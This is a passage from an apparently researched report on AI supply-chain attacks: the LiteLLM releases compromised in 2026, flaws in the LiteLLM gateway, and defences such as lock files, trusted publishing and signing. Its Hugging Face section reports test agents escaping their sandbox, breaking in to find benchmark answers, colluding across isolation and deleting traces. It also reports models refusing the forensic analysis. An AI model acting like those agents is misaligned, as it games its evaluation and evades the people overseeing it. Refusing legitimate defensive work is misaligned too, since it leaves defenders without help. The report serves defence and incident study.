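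The 40-minute figure has the better source, because LiteLLM worked with PyPI to remove the packages. But it would mean that PyPI quarantined them about half an hour before the first known discovery of the attack, which FutureSearch made at 11:48, according to Integrity360. Somebody else may have reported the packages earlier, or 11:48 may be when FutureSearch published its findings.

The difference matters for estimating how many people installed the packages. Anyone deciding whether to check a particular machine can use the window LiteLLM gives, which doesn't depend on resolving that difference. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded it from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected.

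Users of the official Docker image were safe in March, because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not install LiteLLM from PyPI. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected. People using the Python package on their own computers or in build pipelines were therefore more at risk than those running the standard gateway.

### October: a published key that nobody revoked

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents that write code. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file from the repository's history and listed the exposed keys to revoke. Wang (2026) writes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that they never revoked the master key.

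Only revoking the key would have made it useless, because removing a file from a repository's history does little once the file has been public. Bots constantly copy new commits in search of keys, and GitHub can keep an old commit available to anyone who knows its address. Wang's post links to the original commit, so it was evidently still available five months later.

An attacker used the key on 10 October. LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token so that the agents on it could propose code changes. The token came from the personal account of someone who owned the company's GitHub organisation, and it had no limits on what it could do. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents with access to only a few repositories.

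The attacker now had an owner's access to every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but according to Wang, this check does not apply to the kind of token the attacker had stolen.

That same evening, the attacker added workflows to temporary branches in two of LiteLLM's repositories. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that these workflows sent the secrets available to the build system to an outside address, and that the attacker deleted the records of both runs a few minutes later. The secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker then had three identities but published nothing with them for another 11 days.

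### How the attacker approved their own release

LiteLLM kept its release process in a separate, more strictly controlled repository. The attacker first submitted an ordinary-looking proposal to change it, but could not get the required approvals. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. After the change, the release process took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm".

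The last obstacle was the release approval. Normally, one engineer starts a release and a special account approves it, and that account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But the company had temporarily relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

The table combines the times that Wang and The Hacker News give for 21 October.

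| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off restrictions and redirects the release process |
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious images appear on Docker Hub and in GitHub's container registry |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
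| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff find out |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The package was available for about 1 hour 43 minutes, and three quarters of that time came after Machluf's report. LiteLLM's staff found out before 6 a.m. California time. The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

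The official images were infected too, unlike in March. The attacker had replaced the images behind general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so an operator who used one of those labels could have installed the malware on the gateway itself. LiteLLM says customers using its private enterprise release were not affected.

### What the October version stole

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two malicious programs that both ran whenever Python started. The first used a ".pth" file like the one in March. The second was in sitecustomize.py, which Python also loads at startup if it exists. System administrators normally use that file for local settings.

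The first program collected cloud tokens, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI coding tools. It also had code to extract saved provider credentials and the list of configured models from LiteLLM gateways. The second program was a backdoor. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), it checked a GitHub repository every hour for a server address, then downloaded and ran whatever Python code the attacker had put on that server.

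Victims had to replace their keys from a clean machine. On an infected computer, the backdoor could have let attackers steal a new key as soon as someone saved it.

PyPI usually offers a package both as ready-to-install files and as a source code archive. The October malware was only in the ready-to-install files. The source archive had an altered build configuration but no malware, so someone who inspected only the archive could easily have missed the attack.

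### Why the March repairs did not prevent the October attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate and replaced its maintainers' credentials. On 30 March, it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline with isolated build environments and stricter checks. It also began signing its Docker images so that users could confirm where the images came from.

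These changes addressed how the attackers first got in, which was by stealing a PyPI token and bypassing the pipeline. In October, the attacker took over the pipeline instead. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine.

Wang argues that the relaxed approval rule was not decisive, because an attacker with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. This is probably right, since the attacker had already switched off other restrictions. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens for the release mainly to attract less attention. Still, removing the rule would have taken a little longer and left another trace in the logs.

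Nobody reacted to the traces the attacker did leave. The attacker began overriding the release repository's protections about an hour and a half before the package appeared, and finished half an hour before it did. An alert that woke somebody when those protections changed could have stopped the release.

The more basic mistakes were leaving the master key active and giving an experimental tool an owner's token. Either mistake alone would have done much less damage. Someone with the leaked key could have done little if the system only had access to one unimportant repository, and the owner's token might never have caused trouble if outsiders couldn't get into the system.

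After discovering the attack, LiteLLM removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure was safe. It also set out to revoke all tokens for internal systems and outside services, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. In November, it stopped signing its images with a stored key, so an intruder can no longer steal a signing key. This change would not have prevented the October attack.

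### How many organisations lost something?

The largest figures for the March attack come from CloudSEK, a security company that in August published a reconstruction of the stolen data. CloudSEK lists more than 2,500 companies and says 434,000 CI/CD pipelines were potentially exposed. SC Media's headline reported this as an attack that had "impacted" more than 2,500 organisations.

The 434,000 are captured files and records of data being sent out, and one pipeline can produce many of them (The Hacker News, 2026). CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, but it had not removed duplicates or verified the total independently. The company would not say whether any of the organisations on its list, which includes Nvidia and Samsung, had disputed being there. Its "high confidence" label describes the evidence that an organisation was exposed, and does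 not mean that anyone used the organisation's keys.

The total also seems too large for LiteLLM alone. The October version had about 49,000 downloads, even though it was on PyPI for more than twice as long as LiteLLM says the March versions were. If one file is roughly one job, 434,000 jobs in 40 minutes is hard to believe. Much of the data probably came from pipelines that ran the compromised Trivy in the days before. SOCRadar, quoted in CPO Magazine, seems to take a similar view, calling the 40 minutes "the closing act, not the whole play".

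Far fewer victims are confirmed. Checkmarx said that attackers used credentials obtained through the Trivy attack to get into its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. The Hacker News also lists Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, as a confirmed victim, based on a statement by Mercor. LiteLLM is a confirmed victim of the Trivy attack, and telnyx is another if PyPI's account is correct.

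The true number of victims is probably between this handful and CloudSEK's 2,500. A company that replaced its stolen keys in time has little reason to announce the theft, and some companies may never have found out. Stolen keys can also cause harm months later. Akamai reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP after the March attacks, which would give Vect ways into company networks.

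*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads for the October version. The number of affected organisations must be smaller. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through that version.

But Wiz saw the attacker trying out stolen logins for Amazon's cloud within about four and a half hours of the release. A victim who waited until the next working day to replace their keys could have been too late.

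Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker. Both attacks used the same startup-file method, but how it worked was public by October, so the shared method is weak evidence that the same people were responsible.

### What criminals do with stolen AI keys

The October attacker tested which of Amazon's AI models each stolen Amazon login could use. Wiz recognised this as the first step of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models through someone else's cloud account at the owner's expense. Wang found that the attacker had also searched LiteLLM's own systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

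Such keys are more convenient for criminals than the open Ray clusters were, because a stolen provider key gives access to the strongest commercial models with no setup, and the requests run on the provider's hardware. The provider sees a valid key, so the victim may notice nothing until the bill arrives. A spending limit on each key reduces the possible loss, and a separate key for each program makes it easier to tell which key leaked.

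CPO Magazine reports that secrets stolen in the March attack were already being traded on Telegram channels. It is not clear how many were keys to AI models, or what buyers paid for them.

Losing its cloud credentials would probably harm the contract company more than losing its OpenAI key. A stranger with the key could spend the company's money and send requests in its name. The cloud credentials might give access to its customers' contracts and the weights of its own model, and issuing new passwords wouldn't make those secret again.

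### Getting the keys through flaws in the gateway

An attacker can also target a gateway's keys without tampering with a release. In 2026, LiteLLM fixed several vulnerabilities that could have exposed those keys.

One flaw was in the code that checks whether a customer's key is valid (CVE-2026-42208). It allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. This was an especially bad place for such a flaw because a gateway has to process a key before verifying who sent it. Another flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could let someone without a login reach management functions by falsifying the website name in a request. LiteLLM says this worked only under three conditions.

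In March, a few days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM reported an accidental leak. Companies can add their own safety checks, called guardrails, to the gateway. If a guardrail returned the whole request in its result, LiteLLM could write the sender's API key in plain text to its spending logs and monitoring data. Any administrator who could read the logs could see the key.

LiteLLM also fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-30623) in the tool-connection feature that the credential thieves in Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy study apparently tried to use. LiteLLM plays down the risk because an attacker first needed a valid key to the gateway, and since version 1.83.7 the user must also be an administrator. The fix was already available when the thieves tried, so they were presumably looking for gateways that nobody had updated or that accepted requests without a key.

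## Hugging Face: an intrusion through the dataset pipeline

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the site from which the contract company and many others download their models. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They got in by uploading datasets that Hugging Face's servers opened automatically, and they gained administrator access to internal clusters and write access to private source code. Hugging Face found no changes to the models, datasets or software it offers the public.

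### Why Hugging Face opens strangers' files

Many programs fetch a model or dataset from Hugging Face by name when they start, without anyone checking the files first, so a tampered model could spread as widely as the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

An unsafe model file normally endangers whoever downloads and loads it. Datasets also put Hugging Face itself at risk, because its servers read uploaded datasets so that visitors can see the first rows and search the contents. The programs that do this, called workers, run in containers on a production cluster and follow a configuration from the uploader that gives the location and format of the data. In July, the workers also held passwords and cloud keys for internal systems, so a stranger's instructions and the company's secrets were in the same place, as they had been in the build jobs at Ultralytics.

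### Two flaws in reading datasets

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two flaws that each let a malicious dataset run code. The company revised this account on 27 July in a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security company Elastic explains that the first flaw only exposed files, while the second allowed code to run.

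The first flaw involved HDF5, a format for large collections of data. An HDF5 file can point to another file that holds its raw data. The agents uploaded HDF5 files that pointed to locations on the worker's disk. The worker read the data at those locations and returned it through Hugging Face's public API as if it were part of the dataset.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that the agents got cloud keys and a database password this way from the worker's environment variables, as well as source code showing how the worker processed a configuration. Hugging Face had a list of permitted web addresses, which had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to make the worker fetch data from internal addresses. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, this list covered only remote addresses, so it did not apply to files on the worker's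 disk.

The second flaw was in the software that works out where each piece of a large dataset is stored. It accepted templates, which are short expressions that a program evaluates to fill in a value. Where the software expected a number, the agents supplied a template that ran Python code. SGLang's developers had made the same kind of mistake with the chat templates in model files.

Both attacks used features that are convenient on a researcher's own computer, where the files and the secrets belong to the same person. These features became dangerous when Hugging Face made them available on its servers to anyone who could upload a dataset. Banning pickle files would not have prevented either attack, because neither used pickle.

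### From one worker to cluster administrator

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They had administrator access by that night.

A cloud machine can get its own temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. Hugging Face's containers could reach this address, so the agents took the machine's credentials and used them to request tokens for a storage component with much broader rights. That component could start containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped it from starting one with full privileges and the host's files attached. At 19:53 UTC, the agents started such a container and became root on the host. They did not need a flaw in the container software, such as those in NVIDIA's toolkit.

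Six minutes later, they logged in to an internal database with the password they had taken from the worker. Between 20:23 and 21:32, they read the cluster's stored secrets, including one record that held 136 keys. According to Delinea, the rest of the intrusion depended on two of these keys.

One key let new devices join Hugging Face's private network. The agents enrolled their own devices 181 times, which gave them a route to internal build systems. noze reports that the agents reached 181 devices, probably misreading the same figure.

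The other key belonged to an access broker, an internal service that connects to Hugging Face's clusters. The broker used one shared credential for many clusters, and Hugging Face had mistakenly given that credential unlimited rights. At 22:43, less than three hours after becoming root on one machine, the agents used the credential to become administrators of two clusters within a second. Delinea writes that the same mistake affected other clusters and that the agents reached most of them. OpenAI later gave a narrower account, in which the agents had administrator access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another.

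The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. The key was more useful than a stolen token because they could use it to make valid tokens whenever they needed them.

### The reach into source control

Hugging Face keeps private source code on GitHub. The agents used the stolen secrets to control an automated account there that could edit repositories and open pull requests. They opened a pull request to find out what the build pipeline would run for them.

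Taking over the pipeline could have led to malicious releases, as happened at LiteLLM in October, but Delinea reports that the pipeline's execution policies blocked this. According to OpenAI, the pull request started a workflow that sent a signal over the network, but the change never became part of the main code or a release.

### Who the intruders were

When Hugging Face published its first disclosure, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose it was. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been running them, with some of its usual safeguards turned off, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents used a flaw in a software package proxy to get out of their isolated test environment, then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that the site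 might host them.

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion. No person directed the agents' individual steps. Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports roughly 700.

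### 17,600 actions, most of which failed

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze gives the daily totals.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering the production cluster and gaining administrator access |
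| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and removing traces |

These figures cover the whole campaign, including activity on machines that did not belong to Hugging Face. Delinea counted only 271 actions, or 1.5%, in the phases that reached the internal network.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. Limits Hugging Face had already set blocked some of them. The worker machine's cloud permissions did not let it change anything, and Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The agents also tried twice to reach the main production database, but it accepted connections only from approved addresses.

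The agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a "dry run", which checks whether an action would be permitted without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The dry runs are consistent with his account, but real requests would also have failed because the machine lacked the permissions.

### What the agents accessed, and what they left alone

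The table gives Hugging Face's findings in July, as Delinea and noze report them, and the evidence for each.

| System or data | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | Agents accessed five, with files linked to the ExploitGym and CyberGym tests | Recovered actions |
| Dataset server's internal database | Agents read it but did not change it or copy it in bulk | Database audit log and network records |
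| Customer records | Agents read only technical data about searches on the dataset server | Recovered actions and server logs |
| Private source code | Agents could edit it, but left no unauthorised changes | Review of commits, branches and workflows |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted apps) | No evidence of tampering | Hugging Face's review |
| Published packages and container images | Unchanged | Comparison with expected digests |

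The finding on published packages and images has the best support. A digest is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Comparing digests therefore reveals altered files even if the investigators missed some of the attacker's actions, as long as the attacker couldn't also change the list of expected values.

Showing that nobody read a database is much harder than showing that nobody changed it. An audit log can rule out changes if it recorded every write and the intruder could not edit the log. Network logs show how much data left and where it went, so they can rule out a copy of the whole database, but a few stolen records would be hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

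The list of actions also has gaps. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the actions partly from the agents' own logs, retrieved from an outside machine they had used as a base. Anything the agents did elsewhere could be missing unless Hugging Face's systems recorded it. Even in the recovered data, the first automated scan found only about a quarter of the secrets, and investigators found the rest after decoding the agents' messages.

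Later reports added to the July findings. OpenAI wrote that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories and had got into Hugging Face's internal messaging system. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* showed from traces left on public websites that the agents had searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test. None of this is customer data, so Hugging Face's statement about customers may still be correct.

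One later finding conflicts with the July account, in which Hugging Face had seen the agents use their forged tokens only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI found that an agent had used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, so it may have been part of the five datasets already listed, but Hugging Face had missed how the agent got it.

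The contract company can therefore be fairly confident that the intruders did not alter the model it downloads. It can be less sure that nobody read a private dataset it stored on Hugging Face, although the agents mainly targeted test solutions.

### An alert that did not wake anyone

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The system linked several signals and flagged them as a possible attack. The first disclosure presents this as a success, but the July timeline adds that the system failed to rate the alert as serious enough to call the on-call team, "costing precious time in the response".

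The security team identified the dataset software as the way in and cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC, more than 42 hours after the agents first became root on a host.

Hugging Face needed to analyse thousands of commands, many of them encoded, to find out what had happened. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Hugging Face reports that this reduced days of analysis to hours and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

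### Was only the speed new?

Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) goes further and calls the incident a major failure of security operations rather than a result about AI capability. Horatau mainly criticizes OpenAI's test environment, but noze makes a similar case about Hugging Face.

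Passwords in environment variables, a shared credential with unlimited rights and containers that can reach the metadata service are all familiar problems. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) adds that exploiting the two dataset flaws required no sophisticated methods. A skilled person could have used all of these weaknesses.

Speed alone is a less convincing explanation of what was new. On the busiest day, the agents averaged one recovered action every 11 seconds, and an ordinary scanning program can send requests far faster. But a scanner repeats a fixed list of tests, whereas the agents used each result to decide what to try next and kept this up for days. Delinea, which sells tools for managing credentials, argues that the laborious part of such an attack used to be finding a sequence of small weaknesses that an attacker could usefully combine. Each team at a company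 may accept a small risk in its own system without knowing how it combines with the others. A human attacker might give up after a few hundred failures, but these agents continued through thousands.

InfoQ reports that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but found a way to communicate and worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone. A human team can do this too, but few criminal groups could put hundreds of people on one target for a weekend.

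Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an earlier, faster attack, which the security company Sysdig recorded in May 2026. The attacker entered through a public programming notebook, and an AI agent apparently did the rest, copying a database in under an hour.

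At Hugging Face, the slow response probably mattered more than the agents' speed. If someone had cut off the agents' access within an hour of their gaining root, they would not have become cluster administrators that night, though they might already have read the 136 keys. Even a response that fast would have been too late to stop an attack like the one in May.

### Repairs at Hugging Face and OpenAI

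Hugging Face closed both dataset flaws and blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. It tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start, shut down the access broker to rebuild it, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

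The largest job was replacing every token and key that Hugging Face's infrastructure used, even on clusters that the agents had never entered. Delinea considers this the right response, because a company with long-lived, shared credentials can't prove where a thief has used them. Hugging Face also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. It has begun moving more programs to short-lived identities and plans to flag tokens used from an unexpected place.

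OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In its later technical report, it set out changes to the environment where it trains and tests models:

- High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions around each one.
- High-risk jobs get no internet access, either directly or through another service. Some may use a store of saved web pages.
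- Shared services that these jobs can still reach get their own isolation, or OpenAI replaces them.
- OpenAI uses its own models to search the environment for weaknesses.
- If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

When OpenAI published the report, it was still building a tool to stop a test across the whole company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

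## Which general defences would have stopped these attacks

A company can avoid most malicious releases by waiting a few days before it installs anything new. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, Ultralytics and Cline were each available for less than a day, so a three-day delay would have kept them all out. But a delay does not protect an open Ray cluster or fix a flaw in Triton, and it would not have protected LiteLLM's own release process in October. Every other general defence also misses some attacks.

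### Fixed versions, hashes and a short delay

Waiting to install new releases works because somebody usually notices the malware quickly. PyPI received its first report about the March LiteLLM release 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined it 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, much longer than the 40 minutes LiteLLM gave. PyPI is the better source because it runs the registry.

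In that time, people and build systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer refuses any file whose hash is different. This prevents a build from automatically picking up a new malicious release or an altered file. A list of version numbers without hashes is weaker because the installer can't use it to detect an altered file. A developer who updates the lock file while a malicious release is available can still lock in the malware, so lock files work best when developers also wait before adopting new releases.

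In the Trivy attack, old version tags were changed to point to malicious code. According to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*, the stealer ran before the real scanner, so the workflows seemed to finish normally. A workflow that named the action by its commit hash instead of a version tag would have kept running the old, clean code. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* similarly tells operators to choose container images by digest and to avoid the label "latest" in production.

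The main drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes also arrive late. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating packages, skip the delay for security updates by default. LiteLLM's users faced this problem in October, when the company told them after the attack to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier. But *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) reports that LiteLLM was due to disclose a separate vulnerability on 27 October, six days after the malicious release. Anyone who stayed on the old version after that would have been running software with a publicly known flaw.

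A delay before installing new releases would probably keep most of its value even if it became common, because security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI without waiting for complaints. Some malware could still take longer to find, since users helped expose these attacks. Concerned users sent PyPI the 13 reports it received about the March release, and Ultralytics users noticed the cryptocurrency miner because it was running on their machines.

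### Trusted publishing in March and October

In March, the attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM with a stolen, long-lived PyPI token. With trusted publishing, LiteLLM's pipeline would not have contained such a token. But LiteLLM could not simply have switched it on, because its pipeline ran on CircleCI and PyPI listed only GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState as supported platforms. LiteLLM would also have had to keep the security scanner out of the publishing job, because any code running in that job can request a token.

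LiteLLM made both changes after the March attack, as Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Park points out that the October attack succeeded with these defences in place.

| Protection | In March | In October | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | No | Yes | The attacker started the approved workflow, which got its token as usual |
| Separate release repository | No | Yes | Its approval rules stopped the first attempt, but the owner's token could switch them off |
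| Signed Docker images | No | Yes | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Version tags on Docker Hub that nobody can change | No | Yes | The attacker used a new version number and moved general labels such as "latest" |
| SLSA build provenance | No | Planned, but unclear whether in use | It probably would not have revealed the false source |

Trusted publishing stops an attacker who has only a developer's password or an old registry token, but not one who controls the workflow that the registry trusts. In the October attack, the attacker used two engineers' accounts to start and approve a genuine release. This contradicts Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, which recommended trusted publishing after the March attack on the grounds that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

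A strict approval rule helps only if a single stolen account cannot remove it. Wang concedes that the owner's account at LiteLLM could have removed such a rule. A project can reduce this risk by having very few owners and keeping their tokens out of automated systems.

### What a build attestation can prove

A provenance attestation is useful only if the system that produced it is hard to manipulate. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades build systems on this.

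| SLSA build level | Main requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer provides a record of how the build ran | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Someone changing the file after the build |
| 3 | The service keeps builds from affecting one another, and keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

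Level 3's requirements closely match the attacks on shared build systems. It forbids one build from adding false entries to a cache that another build uses, which is how the attacker got malware into Ultralytics' releases and how Khan's proposed attack on Cline would have worked. It also forbids a build from leaving anything behind that could influence the next one, which PyTorch's reused runners allowed.

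Requiring attestations would also have blocked the March LiteLLM release. The attackers uploaded it from outside the pipeline, so they could not have produced a valid attestation from LiteLLM's workflow. But users would have had to enforce the requirement, and LiteLLM was not yet providing attestations.

The October attack would have been harder to stop. GitHub's standard attestation identifies the repository whose workflow ran the build. That was still LiteLLM's own release repository, even though the attacker had redirected it to a lookalike of the source code, so a user checking the attestation would have seen nothing wrong. LiteLLM now signs its images with a short-lived certificate tied to the same release workflow, so the signature has the same limitation. An attestation that also listed the source code fetched during the build could have revealed the lookalike, but only to a user who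 checked the spelling of its name.

Comparing the release with the public source code would have exposed the October attack. Singh reports that the security company SafeDep compared every file in the malicious version's source archive with LiteLLM's public history. The archive did not match the commit that LiteLLM had tagged as version 1.107.0, but it matched a later commit except for five edited files. Four of those edits also appear in legitimate LiteLLM releases, so a simple comparison would have flagged those releases too. The suspicious change was a single line in the fifth file, which made the build include an extra folder. This check would be far easier to automate if projects built their releases exactly from the source they publish.

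Someone also has to verify the signatures. According to LiteLLM's guide, an operator can configure Kubernetes to reject images that lack the right signature. Amazon's cloud does not check these signatures automatically when it starts a container, and Google's built-in check cannot read LiteLLM's new kind of signature, so operators on those clouds have to add their own check before deployment. They should also trust LiteLLM's first signing key only on images published before the October attack.

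### Signing the model itself

Developers can sign model weights much as they sign software. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a signing tool through the Open Source Security Foundation. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Users can then detect whether a file has been changed, removed or added.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had altered a model there, a signature made on the developer's own systems would have revealed the change. The user would need to know from another source whose signature to expect, since an intruder could replace both the model and its signature. Signing would not have helped against GPUHammer, which changes weights in memory after the program has loaded them.

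A signature identifies the signer but does not show how they trained the model. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a model often has several parents, such as a base model, a smaller set of added weights and several datasets, which may all come from different organisations. They argue that existing attestation systems, including SLSA, cannot represent a history with several parents.

A signature also doesn't make a pickle file safe, because a trusted developer whose computer is infected can unknowingly sign a malicious file. SafeTensors files avoid that danger, so signing and SafeTensors work well together.

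### Credentials that stayed valid too long

Several of the attacks depended on credentials that their owners should already have replaced. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that Trivy's developers disclosed a first break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but missed some. Akamai says the attackers used a token they had stolen three weeks earlier. The table gives the time between each owner's attempted fix and the attacker's use of a credential that still worked.

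| Project | What the owners missed | Time before an attacker used it |
|---|---|---:|
| Trivy | Part of the access stolen in February | 18 days |
| Cline | One npm token, because staff deleted a different one | 6 days |
| LiteLLM | The master key to an experimental system | 136 days |

The easiest remedy is to try the old credential after revoking it and confirm that it no longer works. Cline now does this. If LiteLLM had done the same, it would probably have discovered within minutes that its master key was still active.

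An expiry date is a useful backup when people forget to revoke a credential. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working by late August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. The same limit might not have helped Trivy or Cline, where the attackers returned within three weeks. A 15-minute token is much better for publishing than a 90-day one.

Even very short-lived credentials offer limited protection, as an earlier campaign called Megalodon showed in May 2026. According to Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours*, the malware could steal the identity tokens that GitHub gives to running jobs and use them to "impersonate the GitHub Actions workflow". With that identity, the malware needs only a few seconds to get temporary access to a company's cloud account and a package registry.

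Narrow permissions limit the damage in those seconds because they work before anyone detects the attack. They would have helped with both the owner's token at LiteLLM and the shared cluster credential at Hugging Face.

### The hijacked GitHub accounts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, an attacker began using stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts to steal secrets from build pipelines. The Hacker News reported these figures from the security company Aikido in *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026).

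The attacker first opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to find out where each account could make changes. The attacker then added a program to some of these repositories to collect the secrets and cloud credentials available to their workflows. The program ran in at least 1,806 repositories. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* later put the number at 1,835.

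GitHub does not display saved secrets, even to the repository's owner, but it supplies them to workflows that use them. The attacker therefore had to run a workflow to get the secrets. The attacker usually added the stealer to an existing workflow, then reversed the change within minutes and deleted the logs.

SafeDep counted 8,093 repositories that received malicious changes. Its count is much larger because it includes repositories where the stealer never ran. In 771 of them, the attacker used an npm installation script, which could also infect the computer of a developer who installed the project. Both companies could see only public repositories, and SafeDep searched only their default branches, so the true totals are probably higher. It is not known how many secrets were stolen or how the attacker got the accounts.

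GitHub's new restrictions on outsiders, such as the block on pull_request_target, would not have stopped this campaign, because the stolen accounts belonged to people who already had permission to change the code. Requiring a second person to review changes to the default branch would have blocked some of the attacks, but the attacker also ran workflows on temporary branches. It is therefore safer to keep valuable secrets out of ordinary workflows and release them only to a particular job after somebody approves it.

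Limiting each account's access would have reduced the number of targets. The attacker opened 10,431 of the test pull requests in repositories that the account's owner could reach only as a collaborator or organisation member, so one careless developer can endanger other people's projects. When Aikido checked, 92% of those requests were still open, so most projects had apparently not reacted to the warning. The Hacker News reports that repository settings and account permissions stopped the stealer in some places, but doesn't give a count for either.

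### GPU confidential computing

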